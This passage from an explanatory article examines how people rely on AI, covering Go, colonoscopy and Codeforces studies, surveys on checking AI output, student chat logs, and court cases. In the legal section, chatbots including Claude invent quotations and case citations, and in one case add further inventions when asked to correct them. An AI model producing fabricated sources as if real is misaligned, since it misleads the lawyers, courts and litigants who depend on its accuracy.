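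The ratings are also an imperfect test of unassisted skill. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, and the website had no rule against using AI in them until September 2024 and still can't enforce it. Some users may have gained rating points with AI's help, at the expense of people who worked alone. Since ratings are relative, slower growth means that someone fell behind other users, not that they lost skill.

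### Why Go players could improve while doctors got worse

The three records measure different things:

| | Go | Colonoscopy in Poland | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign of poor performance** | A move that lowers the chance of winning | An examination that finds no adenoma, even if there was none to find | A rating that rises more slowly than other people's |
| **Who decided whether to use AI** | Each player | The clinics, then the date of the examination | Each user, unseen by the researcher |
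| **AI during the test** | Banned | Switched off | Possible |

The Go measure is the most precise because it compares each decision with a better one. A low detection rate may mean that doctors were careless or that their patients were healthy, and a rating may rise slowly because opponents are stronger.

Whether people could choose how to use AI also affects the results. Go professionals decided whether and how to study with it, and because their income depends on playing well without it, they probably chose methods that taught them something. The Polish doctors did not choose which days they had AI, so differences in motivation between users and non-users can't explain their results. On Codeforces, users who turn to AI for answers may have been less interested in improving to begin with.

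The Go and colonoscopy results can both be true because the AI did a different job in each. A Go player chooses a move and learns later what the program would have done, so the player still practises choosing moves in every game. In colonoscopy, the AI does part of the search during the procedure, so the doctor may get less practice at searching alone. When the AI marks a growth, the doctor also doesn't learn whether they would have noticed it themselves.

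The skills differ as well. A Go player who understands why a move works can use that knowledge in later games. Finding adenomas depends heavily on sustained attention, which may slip when doctors expect help and return when they know they won't get any. That would fit the drop in detection among Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, and the lack of a lasting drop among Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using it. The chess players who made more mistakes after being shown the best move may have lost attention in a similar way.

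It is also possible that only the Go result is real. Both results come from before-and-after comparisons, but the evidence from Go is much stronger. Professionals had barely improved for decades before the change, they kept improving for years after it, and their moves came to resemble the AI's. The Polish study covers about six months and has no similar evidence linking the drop to the AI. A larger drop among the doctors who had used the AI most would have been such evidence, but there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

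In other workplaces, the line between AI that teaches and AI that takes over is less clear. Yao describes a study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. Emergency department staff learned more slowly from experience after their hospital adopted a tool that recommended decisions. But at a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant during live chats still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it.

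## What surveys, usage logs and incident reports add

Unlike Go players, doctors and competitive programmers, most people who ask an AI for help with an email, an essay or a legal argument don't leave records that researchers can score. The evidence about them comes from surveys, chatbot logs and mistakes that become public.

### What people say about checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes at work because of AI.

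Both figures are shares of people, not of answers. The 66% doesn't separate people who occasionally skip a check from those who never check, or people who accept an AI's birthday present ideas from those who accept its figure for a drug dose. The 56% reflects only mistakes that people know about. Someone who never checks AI output will find few mistakes in it, so a careful office could report more mistakes than a careless one.

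Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of the more than 32,000 workers in the study intentionally use AI at work, and that almost half admit to using it inappropriately. The true share of inappropriate use could be higher, since few people gain by admitting it and some may hide it.

A smaller survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), asked 319 people who used AI in office and professional work about particular tasks. The respondents, recruited online, described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated on five-point scales whether six kinds of thinking, such as analysing and evaluating ideas, took more or less effort with AI than without it.

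In the survey, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This could be a sign of over-reliance, but people may also have been confident in the AI because it was good at the task and so needed less checking. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody graded the AI's answers.

Some respondents said they didn't think critically because they were short of time or didn't see checking as part of their job. Others said they found it hard to improve the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that people may check least where they are least able to spot a mistake.

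Self-reports are weak evidence of checking, partly because people can't easily observe their own thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, so they asked about actions that reflect critical thinking. They first showed respondents examples, such as verifying a piece of code or checking the tone of an email. The examples made the question clearer but may also have prompted people to remember checks they would not otherwise have mentioned, or to describe a quick glance as a check.

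Survey respondents who honestly say they check an AI's answers may mean only that they read them and find them plausible, which would not catch a plausible error. People can also be wrong about what they looked at, as pilots in the early cockpit research were when they remembered seeing confirming cues that had never appeared.

### What chat logs record

Chat logs don't rely on people's memory because they contain what people typed. Anthropic analysed conversations between students and its chatbot, Claude. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, the company started with one million conversations from people with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 that concerned academic work, which covered 18 days.

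Fan reports that about 47% of these conversations were "Direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and received an answer with little further engagement. Students mostly handed over demanding work. Creating something new accounted for 39.8% and analysis for 30.2%, far more than simpler tasks.

The sample overrepresented computer science students, who made up 38.6% of users but only 5.4% of US students. The results also describe conversations, so a student who asked 50 short questions counted 50 times, and students who never used Claude weren't counted.

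Fan also cites a 2026 analysis of Claude's users in general. The most common way of using Claude was to delegate a task and receive the result, which users did in 32.6% of conversations. The analysis of students used different categories and a different sample, so comparing the two doesn't show that students delegate more than other people.

Usage logs also don't record whether a student who makes a direct request copies the answer. Suppose three students each ask Claude to solve the same equation and then close the chat. The first copies the answer into an assignment, the second compares it with a solution already worked out on paper, and the third decides it looks wrong and ignores it, but their logs are identical. A long conversation can be equally misleading, since a student may ask for six revisions of an essay and submit the last one unread.

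Counting how often users question or correct an answer would help researchers measure how often people check it, but would miss those who check elsewhere. Someone who looks up an answer in a textbook and finds it is right has no reason to tell the chatbot. Logs also rarely contain the person's own first answer, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate from them. Without knowing the right answer, researchers can't tell over-reliance from appropriate reliance.

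Logs are more useful when the same system also tests people. Fan describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained.

This is what one would expect if students were copying answers and learning less. But the evidence, like that from the Polish colonoscopy study, is only a before-and-after comparison.

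### A brief with invented quotations

Incident reports can show how a particular error happened. For example, chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones, and lawyers have filed these in court. When a judge demands an explanation, the response can describe in unusual detail how someone came to rely on an AI.

One such account comes from *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change to the drugs covered by a military health programme. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with 30 years' experience, had to write a response to Fivehouse's request to add material to the record.

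On 22 December 2025, Renfer discovered that he had saved another document over his draft. He testified that he panicked and used AI to catch up. He did not go back to verify the quotations, and he told his legal assistant to file the document.

Some of the errors were easy to find. Renfer cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295, and several of his quotations contained words that appear nowhere in the decisions he named. Fivehouse pointed out the problems in his reply, and the court confirmed them.

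Renfer first blamed a clerical error, saying he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He didn't mention AI until a hearing in March 2026, when the judge questioned him about the false passages one by one. He said he "could have sworn" he had edited the document.

The court found that Renfer had knowingly submitted a document containing fabricated quotations. He argued that the error was unintentional because he had meant to check, but the court rejected this argument. It limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered serious professional consequences. According to news reports, the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing.

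Renfer's legal arguments were valid, so they didn't need the support the AI invented. It is unclear why he skipped the check. He may have trusted the AI too much, believed he had already checked, or known the risk and taken it because he was short of time. A warning about AI errors might help if he trusted the AI too much, but would do little in the other two cases. His testimony also shows why surveys of checking are unreliable. If he really believed he had edited the document, he would have said in a survey that he had checked it.

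In other cases, somebody checked the draft, but errors still reached the court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft by Claude. Although the lawyer knew about these errors, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. It contained more inventions, and the judge fined him $1,000.

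A senior partner in Delaware blamed a paralegal's check for failing to catch invented quotations in a brief. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the partner's corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### What the errors lead to

The penalties vary widely. A US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it. That court said a cursory search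 of its database would have exposed many of the errors in the lawyer's submissions.

These errors also harm other people. Staff at the European court spent considerable time verifying the lawyer's submissions and writing to the others involved. Invented cases have ended up in rulings too. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. The database includes a Canadian arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent sources, and a criminal case in which Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order.

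But Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### Why the cases give no error rate

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. These cases show that people copy AI output into important documents without checking it properly. They don't show how often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people checked, or filed unchecked without errors. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but 0.02% of ten million.

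AI use in legal work is probably widespread. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Successful checks don't appear in public incident reports. If the Louisiana lawyer had corrected the quotations by hand after his clerk found them, nobody outside the firm would have known that the AI had made a mistake. Under-reliance is just as hard to see, because no court reprimands a lawyer for ignoring an AI's correct suggestion and missing a good argument. A collection of incidents will therefore always make over-reliance look like the main problem.

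The number of errors is uncertain too. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that much invented material probably goes unnoticed, that judges don't mention all of what they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

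Even counts of published decisions differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three US counts from early June. Charlotin had 1,058 cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797.

The missing total also makes it hard to compare groups. About 60% of Charlotin's US cases at that time involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. This doesn't show that lawyers are more careful, because the two groups would have the same rate of known cases if people representing themselves also filed 60% of all AI-assisted documents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives the same warning about a British collection, in which 64% of entries concern people without lawyers.

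Trends are a little more informative, since a steady fall in cases while AI use grows would suggest a falling error rate. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Delays may explain some of the decline, however. In early May the database listed 1,398 cases, including dozens from late April. The November figures imply 1,406 up to the end of March alone, so Charlotin must have added many older cases after early May, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. Courts also take time to respond. The Delaware partner filed the faulty brief in January, and the court imposed its penalty in November.

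The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Elrod notes that AI often used to invent whole cases, but now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real ones. To find these errors, a judge has to read the case rather than just check that it exists.

A random sample of court filings would give a better estimate than any collection of incidents. Researchers could check every citation in the sample, whether or not anyone had complained, and do the same for filings from before ChatGPT. Lawyers also misquoted cases before they had chatbots, so the older filings would provide the baseline that incident reports lack.
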